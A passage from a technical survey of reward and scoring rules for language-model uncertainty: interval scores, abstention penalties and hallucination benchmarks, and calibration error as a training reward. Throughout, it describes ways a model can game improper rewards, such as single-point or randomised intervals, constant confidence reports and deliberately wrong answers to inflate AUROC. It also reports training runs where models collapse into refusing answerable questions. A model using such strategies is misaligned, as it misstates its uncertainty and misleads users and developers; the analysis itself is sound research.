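Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, showed with an example that this score is not proper. They take a quantity between 0 and 1 that usually falls near one of the two ends. The ideal central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is 0.966. A second forecaster ignores the distribution and chooses at random, reporting the full range from 0 to 1 with 90% probability and the single value 0.5 otherwise. The coverage is again 90%, but the average width is 0.900, so the random intervals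 get the better score.

The Winkler score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the ideal interval ahead of the random ones. The ideal interval averages 0.98, while the random ones average 1.65 because the single value 0.5 is usually far from the truth.

An agent can exploit the CWC, as Pinson and Tastu define it, even more simply by always reporting a single point. The average width is then zero, and because the CWC multiplies width by the penalty, the score is also zero. This is the best possible score, and the agent gets it with 0% coverage, however large $\eta$ is.

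*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in how researchers compare methods of *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to build intervals with a guaranteed average coverage. Researchers usually prefer the method that gives shorter intervals at the same coverage. The paper gives the example of two doctors who estimate recovery times for patients, 60% of whom recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three-quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest, chosen at random, "0 to 0". Both have 60% coverage, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years to Alice's 4, so the comparison favors Bob.

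The general recipe can be applied to any interval method. With probability $1-p$, the method returns an empty interval or a single point. Otherwise it returns the interval for a higher level, the target divided by $p$, which keeps average coverage on target. This reduces the average width when the higher-level interval has less width per unit of coverage. Alice's interval uses 6.67 years of width per unit of coverage (4 divided by 0.6), while Bob's longer one uses 6.25. The recipe doesn't help for a single normal belief, because each further bit of coverage requires more width than the last.

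Min and colleagues tested replacing some intervals with single points and widening the rest, using artificial data with noise in two separate clumps. An interval that already spans both clumps can gain coverage with little extra width. At a target of 80%, they replaced 4% of the intervals with points. The average length fell from 21.9 to 21.3, while coverage rose from 79.2% to 79.9%. The gain is small, but it requires no knowledge about the data.

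If the original method has the right coverage for every kind of input, the randomised one provably does too, because the random choice ignores the input. Checking coverage separately for different groups would therefore not expose the trick. The proposed check is *interval stability*, which measures how much the interval for one input changes over repeated runs.

This check would catch Bob, but it could miss a trained model that gives its single points on questions with some irrelevant feature, such as an odd number of words, because that model would answer consistently each time. Rewording the questions might expose the pattern. A language model's bounds can also vary even when it reports honestly. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each query may draw on only part of what the model believes.

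When questions differ in difficulty, an agent can exploit the reward without choosing its intervals at random. Suppose its beliefs are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the questions and 4 on the other half. Honest 90% intervals have widths of 3.3 and 13.2, or 8.2 on average. If the agent instead gives 97% intervals on the easy questions and 83% intervals on the hard ones, overall coverage is still 90%, but the average width falls to 7.7. Any reward based only on average coverage and average width therefore favours moving coverage from hard questions to easy ones. For a given overall coverage, the average width is smallest when the belief density at the bounds is equal on both kinds of question, which is also the rule that the hit-minus-width reward imposes.

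Researchers have used these scores to train models as well as evaluate them. According to Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri, in *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (2024), an influential method used the CWC to train neural networks that output both bounds directly. The CWC depends on how many intervals contain the true value. That count changes abruptly when a bound crosses the true value, so ordinary gradient-based training can't use it, and the early work relied on heuristic searches instead. Later researchers replaced the count with a smooth approximation. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the approximation because it only requires a number for each output, so a developer could use the CWC unchanged as the reward.

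Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri propose a loss that penalises the widest intervals most heavily, because wide forecasts of solar power make grid operators pay for more backup. This is a sensible aim when a model's wide intervals are wider than necessary. But honest intervals are widest in the most uncertain hours, so with average coverage held fixed, the extra penalty probably strengthens the incentive to understate uncertainty in those hours.

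### An improper sum that worked

There is little direct evidence on language models trained with interval rewards. Epstein and colleagues and Qin and Andriushchenko scored the intervals that language models wrote, but did not train models on the scores. Two training studies from 2026 come close. One used intervals but no language model, and the other used a language model that gives single numbers.

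The first is *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) by Ye, Gong and colleagues. Their system, TabCon, reads a table of data and gives an interval for the average outcome at chosen values of the inputs. They train it on simulated data, so they know the true average. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward that has six parts:

- a reward for intervals narrower than those of a fixed reference model
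- a reward for a better weighted interval score than the reference model's
- a penalty when coverage on a dataset leaves a tolerance band around its target
- a penalty when too many misses fall on one side
- an extra penalty for the datasets with the worst undercoverage
- a penalty for widening the intervals by more than an allowance of 0%, 3% or 25%, depending on how complex the dataset is.

The weighted interval score is proper and already penalizes width by the right amount, so adding the first part, which penalizes width again, makes the sum improper. The effect is large because the first part has a weight of 1 and the proper score has a weight of 0.5. If the reference model were perfectly calibrated with normal errors, and the agent could choose each interval freely, the best "90%" interval under the first two parts alone would cover about 26% of outcomes, and the best "95%" interval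 about 10%.

The coverage penalties have to make up for this. They can become strong enough because their weights adapt during training to penalize miscoverage more at the levels where calibration remains poor. But the penalty is zero inside the tolerance band, which leaves an incentive to shrink the intervals until coverage nears the band's lower edge. The penalty also uses coverage averaged over all the points queried in a dataset, which would reward moving coverage from hard points to easy ones.

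None of this did visible harm. Ye and colleagues report that the "95%" intervals covered between 95.3% and 96.5% of the true values on average in four groups of tests. On 13 sets with real input data, coverage ranged from 92.3% to 99.4%. A version trained only with proper scores was close to 95% on average but further off on several kinds of data, and reinforcement learning brought coverage on those kinds closer to 95%.

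The system's design probably explains much of this. Reinforcement learning adjusted only a component that mixes three fixed forecast distributions, with one set of weights for each dataset. That component could not report a single point, choose bounds at random or treat hard points differently from easy ones, except to the extent that the three distributions already did. A language model that writes its own bounds can do all of these things, so TabCon's results are weak evidence of how the same reward would affect it.

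### Squared error and the spread of sampled predictions

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), Park, Chae and colleagues trained language models to predict quantities such as a program's running time or a molecule's solubility. The model gives one number each time, and the researchers sample several answers to the same question. They use the spread of those answers as the model's uncertainty and can construct an interval from it.

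A common reward for such a model is minus the squared error of each answer. If the belief has mean $\mu$ and the model's answers $x$ vary independently of the outcome, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}(x-y)^2 = (\mathbb{E}x - \mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{Var}(y).$$

When a reward penalizes squared error, any random variation in a model's answers adds its full variance to the average error. If the model's belief has a standard deviation of 2, its average squared error is 8 when its answers reproduce that belief and 4 when it always gives the mean. The reward is proper for the mean, so it works for a developer who wants only a point prediction. It causes a problem when someone reads the spread of the answers as the model's uncertainty, because the reward favors answers with no spread. A reward for correctness alone similarly distorts the probabilities with which a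 model picks from a list of options.

Adding a bonus of $\beta$ times the variance of the answers doesn't fix the problem. The average reward then changes by $\beta - 1$ for each unit of variance, so the model does best with zero variance when $\beta$ is below 1 and with unlimited variance when $\beta$ is above 1.

Park and colleagues instead score the answers as a group with the CRPS, the score for a full forecast distribution. With $K$ answers $x_1,\dots,x_K$, the group's reward is

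$$-\frac1K\sum_k |x_k-y| \;+\; \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k,j}|x_k-x_j|.$$

The first term draws the answers towards the truth and the second keeps them apart. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the group's reward would fall without it. In the paper's example, the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Under squared error, 8 gets the lowest reward, −9, while 3 gets −4. Under the group reward, 8 gets 0.36 and 3 gets 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the truth, while 3 adds little to what 4 provides.

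They used Qwen3-4B to compare the two rewards with ordinary supervised training on five datasets. The coverage error is the gap between 90% and the actual coverage of the 90% intervals, averaged over the datasets. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the sampled answers on two of the datasets, in each dataset's units.

| Training | 90% coverage error | Spread, code running time | Spread, molecules' affinity for fat |
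|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error reward | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Supervised | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.219 |
| Group reward (CRPS) | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.128 |

Squared error gave the narrowest spread on all five datasets. When predicting how much memory a program uses, the model gave practically the same number every time, with a standard deviation of 0.002 bytes, although its predictions were off by about 30,000 bytes on average.

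Park and colleagues measured the coverage errors after rescaling every method's spread with the same correction procedure. An error of 0.42 remained even though the procedure could widen intervals that were too narrow. Rescaling relies on differences in spread between questions, so it can't recover information about which questions are hard if training has removed it.

The group reward has a smaller bias in the same direction. Park and colleagues point out that a group of $K$ answers understates the spread term by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, because the sum includes each answer's zero distance from itself. They trained with groups of 12. For a continuous belief, the formula then implies that the answers that maximize the reward have a central 90% range covering only 82.5% of the belief (11/12 of 90%). Dividing by $2K(K-1)$ instead of $2K^2$ would remove this bias.

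On the running-time data, the model trained with the group reward had a spread about a third as wide as the supervised model's and a worse CRPS (0.339 compared with 0.307, where lower is better). Park and colleagues attribute the worse score to a few very hard examples on which the narrow spread hurt the model's CRPS. When they left out the worst 2% of examples, the model trained with the group reward scored better than the supervised model.

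## Tests that reward guessing or abstaining

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. "I don't know" is a coarse report, because it shows only that the model's belief in its best answer fell below some cutoff. The scoring determines which cutoff gives the highest expected score.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and an abstention earns $r$. A model whose best answer is right with probability $p$ earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average by answering. Answering therefore pays when

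$$p-(1-p)L>r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{r+L}{1+L}.$$

| Abstention earns ($r$) | Error costs ($L$) | Answering pays above | Average for answering, belief 0.6 | Average for answering, belief 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining earns no reward, any guess with some chance of success beats "I don't know", so a model that maximises its score always answers. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, even a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain. An abstention reward of 0.3 discourages only weaker guesses, such as one with a 20% chance of success, which earns less than 0.3 on average. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to decide when a model should abandon a line of reasoning.

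A penalty and an abstention reward can set the same threshold. A test that gives 0.75 points for abstaining and has no penalty for errors is equivalent to one that deducts 3 points for an error, apart from the scale and the zero point. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ sets the threshold at $t$.

Whether a model then overclaims or hedges depends on what its readers take an answer to mean. If they assume that a plain answer is at least 75% likely to be right, a model trained with a penalty of 1 overclaims when its belief is between 50% and 75%. A model trained with a penalty of 9, which puts the threshold at 90%, abstains needlessly when its belief is between 75% and 90%.

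### The case against grading by accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers or reward abstaining, and that this helps explain why models still confidently state plausible falsehoods. They had made the same argument in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their proof is that an abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being accepted, however unsure the model is, so giving that answer has a higher expected score.

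A test that rewards guessing can encourage it even if no one trains directly on the test. Developers use test scores to choose between models, datasets and training methods, so they may keep a change that makes a model guess more because it raises accuracy.

The paper illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The researchers first asked the questions unchanged, then asked them again with a note that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

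| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the note, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes more than three times as many errors. Subtracting a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. With the note, GPT-5-mini answers nearly everything and becomes the more accurate model. Only about 9% of its extra answers are right, so abstaining on those questions was reasonable.

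### Which benchmarks penalise wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, mostly from leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know" and deduct no points for errors. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. It is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer can outscore an honest abstention.

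A few scores subtract points for wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many fields, subtracts 1 point for each, according to Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, the same way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" with the same penalty.

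| Test or score | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Omni-MATH, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (hardest level), MuSR, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleQA, when reported as accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| CRAG, as scored in *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Net score, Claude Opus 4.6 system card | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

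Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of the more than 36 frontier models in AA-Omniscience's 2025 results scored below zero. These models would have scored higher by declining every question.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't replace a penalty, because a model could score perfectly on it by gaming the confidence it states.

### Stating the penalty in the question

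Hiding the penalty for errors is unfair because the model can't take it into account, and no single penalty suits both trivia and questions about a lift's load limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The same model should then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

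One test of the effect on incentives used a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Four frontier models used this method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | With the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
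| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who used the penalty would adopt it. But most of this difference comes from applying a penalty rather than from telling the models about it. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still raised every score, by between 0.07 and 0.23. The paper also reports that the check helps under a rubric with no penalty for errors, but there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and gained only 0.01 or 0.02.

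Stating the rubric changed the models' behaviour. Even without the check, all four scored higher when they were told about the penalty, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that errors carried no penalty. But the models adjusted too little. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that models responded even less to penalties. They told 11 frontier models that wrong answers would carry penalties from 1 to 100, and tested them on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 99%, and a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages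 −9.1 per question. The researchers conclude that training has ingrained the habit of answering. Overconfidence would produce the same behaviour, since a model that is sure of every answer has no reason to abstain at any penalty. However, some of the models expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and answered anyway, which suggests that overconfidence isn't the whole explanation.

Kalai and colleagues concede a further weakness of open rubrics, which is that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that handles stated penalties well may therefore still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary request. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess", which many users would find more helpful than an abstention.

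OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page with the same title as the preprint, argues that better models won't make the problem disappear, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. The preprint argues that a handful of separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that favour guessing.

A more serious gap is that none of this shows that grading on accuracy causes a model to guess. The SimpleQA comparisons show only which already trained models a score would favour. Training experiments do provide evidence that the grading causes guessing.

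### Training with a penalty for errors

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on CRAG questions with several rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. By the formula above, its threshold is zero. The others scored right and wrong answers the same way but varied the reward for abstaining.

| Training | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
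|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training that gave no credit for abstaining almost eliminated it, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Raising the reward for abstaining steadily increased it. Between the last two rows, the model withheld another 9.7% of answers, and the share of right answers fell by 6.1 points. So about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, which fits a threshold that moved from 50% to 75%. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well. About 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, where the thresholds imply between 25% and 50%. (These are separate training runs, so the comparison is rough.)

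Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they judge the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which also gives an abstention 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied the penalty when training Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, about 15% of answers were wrong and the model almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, but the model abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones.

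On harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, they trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Their results allow a check on whether each model suits its own penalty:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

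The model trained with a penalty of 10 withholds many answers, and judging by the first row, about three-quarters of them would have been right. Withholding so many right answers would be bad for homework help, but with this penalty answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 91%, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

### When models abstain too much

A high abstention rate doesn't by itself show that a model is too cautious. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B had to answer questions that combine several facts, without documents to consult. After training with a penalty of 1, it abstained on 91% of them. A version trained without credit for abstaining answered nearly all of them and was right only 13% of the time, so the abstentions were mostly sensible.

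Another model in the same study abstained at almost the same rate but was far too cautious. The researchers fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" to training questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained 91% of the time and got 2% right, whereas the original model got 83% right. The model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1 abstained on only 3% of these problems and got 85% right.

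Large penalties can cause the same failure. With a penalty of 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model learned to abstain on everything, for a score of zero. This was not the highest-scoring behaviour, since the model they had trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle under the same penalty of 20. After about 80 training steps, that model was also abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles, and its abstention rate fell back to 10% only by step 300.

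Che and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses points. Abstaining more often then quickly raises the average reward. If the model uses much the same internal signal to decide whether to answer each question, it also starts abstaining on questions it can answer. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns the points that would train it to answer again. Training often includes a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull also weakens as answers become rare. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress.

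They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The model's first word had to be one of two markers, for answering or refusing, so they could measure the exact probability of each. On 500 separate questions that it could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse happened in all three runs. It did not happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions alone, which shows that penalties on hard questions had made the model refuse easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

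These experiments used question sets built to meet the conditions for collapse, and models that refuse in free text might behave differently. The explanation also fits the success of *TruthRL*. Llama's answers to CRAG questions, when it had documents to consult, earned an average reward slightly above zero before training, so refusing every question would not have raised the average.

The choice of training questions can help discourage needless abstention. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes abstention as the easier way to earn reward when a model must judge whether the evidence it receives is sufficient, because abstaining correctly takes only that judgement, while answering correctly also requires solving the problem. The paper proposes adding irrelevant material to questions that the model can still answer from the evidence,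 so that it learns not to abstain just because some of the material is irrelevant.

### Averaging the tests into a confidence reward

Each fixed penalty trains a model for a single confidence threshold, so a developer whose users face different stakes would need several models or one that adapts. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues describe an ideal they call *behavioural calibration*, in which the user can state any threshold and the model answers only if its confidence is at least that high.

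They first trained Qwen3-4B for this directly, giving each mathematics problem a random threshold $t$, stated in the prompt, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers. The model learned to abstain more, but the threshold had little effect on when it did so. It abstained too often even when $t$ was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers when $t$ was 1. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on varying stated penalties, and its behavior changed in the right direction, but only weakly. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), reports fine control over the target with general abilities largely intact.

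The alternative is to have the model always answer and state a confidence $c$. Software can then withhold the answer from any user whose threshold is above $c$. To score the statement, the developer can average over thresholds, as before, now using the tests with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. If $w(t)$ is the weight on threshold $t$, the reward is

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt \quad\text{if right},\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt \quad\text{if wrong}.$$

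Tan and colleagues prove that any continuous, non-negative weighting gives a proper reward, as long as the first integral is finite for $c$ below 1. With the weight $2(1-t)$, the factor $1-t$ cancels in the second integral:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(c)&=\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c-c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2,\\
g(c)&=-\int_0^c 2t\,dt=-c^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

This is the RLCR reward, under which an honest attempt at a hard question still earns slightly more than giving up. The weight turns each test into the earlier version with doubled rewards, $2(1-t)$ for a right answer and $-2t$ for a wrong one. Equal weights would instead give a total of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which is the "Brier-log hybrid" that Tan and colleagues tested.

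Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with this reward and compared it with a version trained on correctness alone. The table gives a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, confidence reward | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.5% | 75.5% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
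| AIME 2025 | 60.8% | 62.1% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 39.5% | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Accuracy did not fall, and calibration improved greatly. The paper also describes calibration as a skill that transfers to other subjects, since calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 after. But the trained model got only 6% of those questions right, so its stated confidence still averaged about 50%. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it would have answered at least 40% of the questions wrong.

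Che and colleagues recommend the same approach, with a larger bonus for right answers, as a remedy for collapse. The model always answers during training, so it can't learn to abstain, and the developer applies the threshold only afterwards. On the question mix that had led their small model to stop answering, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that its written confidence would improve as much.

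Mohamadi and colleagues found that, on MATH, models trained with fixed penalties matched one trained with an RLCR-style reward when the test did not penalise errors, and scored higher when it did, especially when the penalty was large. The RLCR reward's weighting of thresholds, $2(1-t)$, may explain this, because only 1% of the weight lies above 0.9. A model that is 88% confident in an answer but states 94% loses just 0.004 on average under the RLCR reward. If it then answers a user for whom an error carries a penalty of 10, it loses 0.32 on average compared with abstaining. A developer with such users can put more weight on high thresholds. Wu and colleagues tried a weighting that emphasises both ends of the range. It improved the ratio of right to wrong answers across thresholds more than the RLCR weighting did on all three mathematics tests, but calibration was slightly worse on the two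 AIME sets.

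## Calibration error, ranking measures and contest places as rewards

A developer who wants a calibrated model might reward low calibration error directly. The expected calibration error (ECE) is defined only for a set of answers, so the reward for each report depends on all the others.

Suppose a model's beliefs are accurate, and it is 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest. It could report these beliefs, or state 60% for every answer.

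| Reports | ECE, unlimited questions | Average ECE, 100 questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.031 | 0.24 |

With unlimited questions, the ECE doesn't distinguish the two. With 100 questions, it favours the constant report, which makes it improper.

The advantage comes from sampling error. In any finite set, the share of right answers in each bin differs a little from the honest report by chance. With $q_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $a_i$ for its outcome, the earlier formula for the ECE simplifies to

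$$\frac1N\sum_m\Bigl|\sum_{i\in B_m}(q_i-a_i)\Bigr|.$$

When all reports share one bin, a surplus of right answers on easy questions can cancel a shortage on hard ones, but in separate bins the two errors add up. Replacing every report with the average report therefore never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves the same for several smoother measures that don't use bins.

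The effect is extreme if the evaluator groups only identical reports. Hartline and colleagues consider events whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest reports then all differ, so each forms its own group. The ECE is therefore the average gap between the reported probability and the outcome, 0 or 1, which is about 0.48. Stating 50% every time gives an ECE of about 0.04 with 100 events.

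### Offsetting past errors

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has another way to lower the ECE. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with events in blocks of three. In each block, the first event is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%.

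A strategic forecaster also starts with 50%. If the first event happens, the forecaster states 50% again for the second event, knowing that it won't happen. If the first event doesn't happen, the forecaster states 50% for the third, knowing that it will. Each block then contains two forecasts of 50%, and exactly one of those two events happens, so the ECE is 0. Over 100 blocks, honest forecasts have an average ECE of about 0.013, because the coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time. The strategic forecasts have twice the Brier score of the honest ones, 0.167 against 0.083.

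The problem also arises outside contrived examples. Haghtalab and colleagues show that, for any long enough sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, some strategy achieves a far lower smooth calibration error (a version without bins) than honest reporting does.

A model that answers a training batch without seeing any outcomes can't use this trick, but it can still state the average. An agent that keeps a record of its forecasts over a season could do both.

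### Calibration measures that favour honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues ask whether any calibration measure avoids these problems. They call a measure *truthful* if honest forecasts at least approximately minimise its expected value. It should also be *complete*, meaning that the error of accurate forecasts approaches zero as they accumulate, and *sound*, meaning that the error of systematically wrong forecasts does not approach zero. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, since honest forecasts of a fair coin score 0.25 however many there are.

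Their own measure computes the smooth calibration error on a random selection of the forecasts and averages it over all possible selections. A forecaster can't reliably cancel an old error with a new one, because the selection may include only one of them. Under this measure, the expected error of honest forecasting is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable expected error, however long the sequence is.

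Hartline and colleagues achieve exact truthfulness in an easier setting, where the forecaster makes all reports before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. Their *averaged two-bin calibration error* splits the reports at a random boundary $b$ between 0 and 1 and averages over the boundary:

$$\mathbb{E}_b\,\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{q_i<b}(q_i-a_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{q_i\ge b}(q_i-a_i)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

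Because the variances of independent outcomes add, each question contributes $p_i(1-p_i)/N^2$ of noise whichever bin its report falls in. A forecaster therefore cannot reduce this noise by moving reports between bins. The rest of the expected value is the same formula with each outcome $a_i$ replaced by its probability $p_i$, and honest reports make it zero. The usual squared ECE divides by the size of each bin, so its noise depends on how the forecaster groups the reports.

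If the 100 questions in the opening example are drawn at random from an even mixture of the two kinds, this measure averages 0.0015 for honest reports and 0.0024 for stating 60% every time. But if the set always contains exactly 50 of each kind, the two tie at 0.0015. Even with random draws, the advantage of honesty is only $0.09/N$ for $N$ questions, while under the Brier score it is 0.09 for any number of questions. The advantage shrinks under any complete measure, because the constant forecaster is also calibrated, so its error must also approach zero as the number of questions grows. Such measures are therefore better suited to auditing calibration than to use as the only reward.

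Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful for forecasts made in sequence, even if the outcomes are independent. They illustrate this with a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose $n$ fair coin flips precede $n$ events that are certain to happen, and by bad luck every flip comes up 0. An honest forecaster has then stated 50% for $n$ things that did not happen. If the forecaster keeps stating 50% for the certain events, the whole record looks perfectly calibrated, so with enough forecasts a sound and complete measure must score this better than an honest forecast of 100%.

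That run of luck has probability $2^{-n}$, so the result matters less in practice than it may sound. Gokul and colleagues also construct a measure for which the ratio of honest forecasting's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. To build it, they subtract an allowance for sampling error from the smooth calibration error, set negative results to zero, and add a little of the Brier score. All these theorems concern a forecaster who knows the true probabilities or acts on its beliefs as if they were true.

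### Rewards for ranking

Some developers care less about exact confidence values than about which answers to trust first, which two measures capture. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average of the error rates among the answers included so far, as answers are added from most to least confident, so lower is better.

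AUROC and AURC depend only on the order of the reports. A model that states 99% and 98% where it believes 90% and 30% gets the same scores as an honest one, and so does a model that states 2% and 1%. Neither measure gives a model any incentive to correct a distortion that preserves the order.

Using AUROC as a reward would also encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. In the opening example, honest effort gives an AUROC of 0.81. If the model deliberately gives wrong answers to the hard half, with low confidence, accuracy falls from 60% to 45% but AUROC rises to 0.95, because the wrong answers are easier to pick out. AURC gets worse because it also depends on how many answers are wrong.

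Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, turn AURC into a training reward called RLSR. They pool 1,536 responses (32 to each of 48 questions) and sort them by stated confidence. A right answer earns a weight that grows with its rank, and a wrong answer loses the same weight. With $N$ responses ranked from the least confident, rank $r$ has the weight

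$$\frac1N+\frac1{N-1}+\dots+\frac1{N-r+1}.$$

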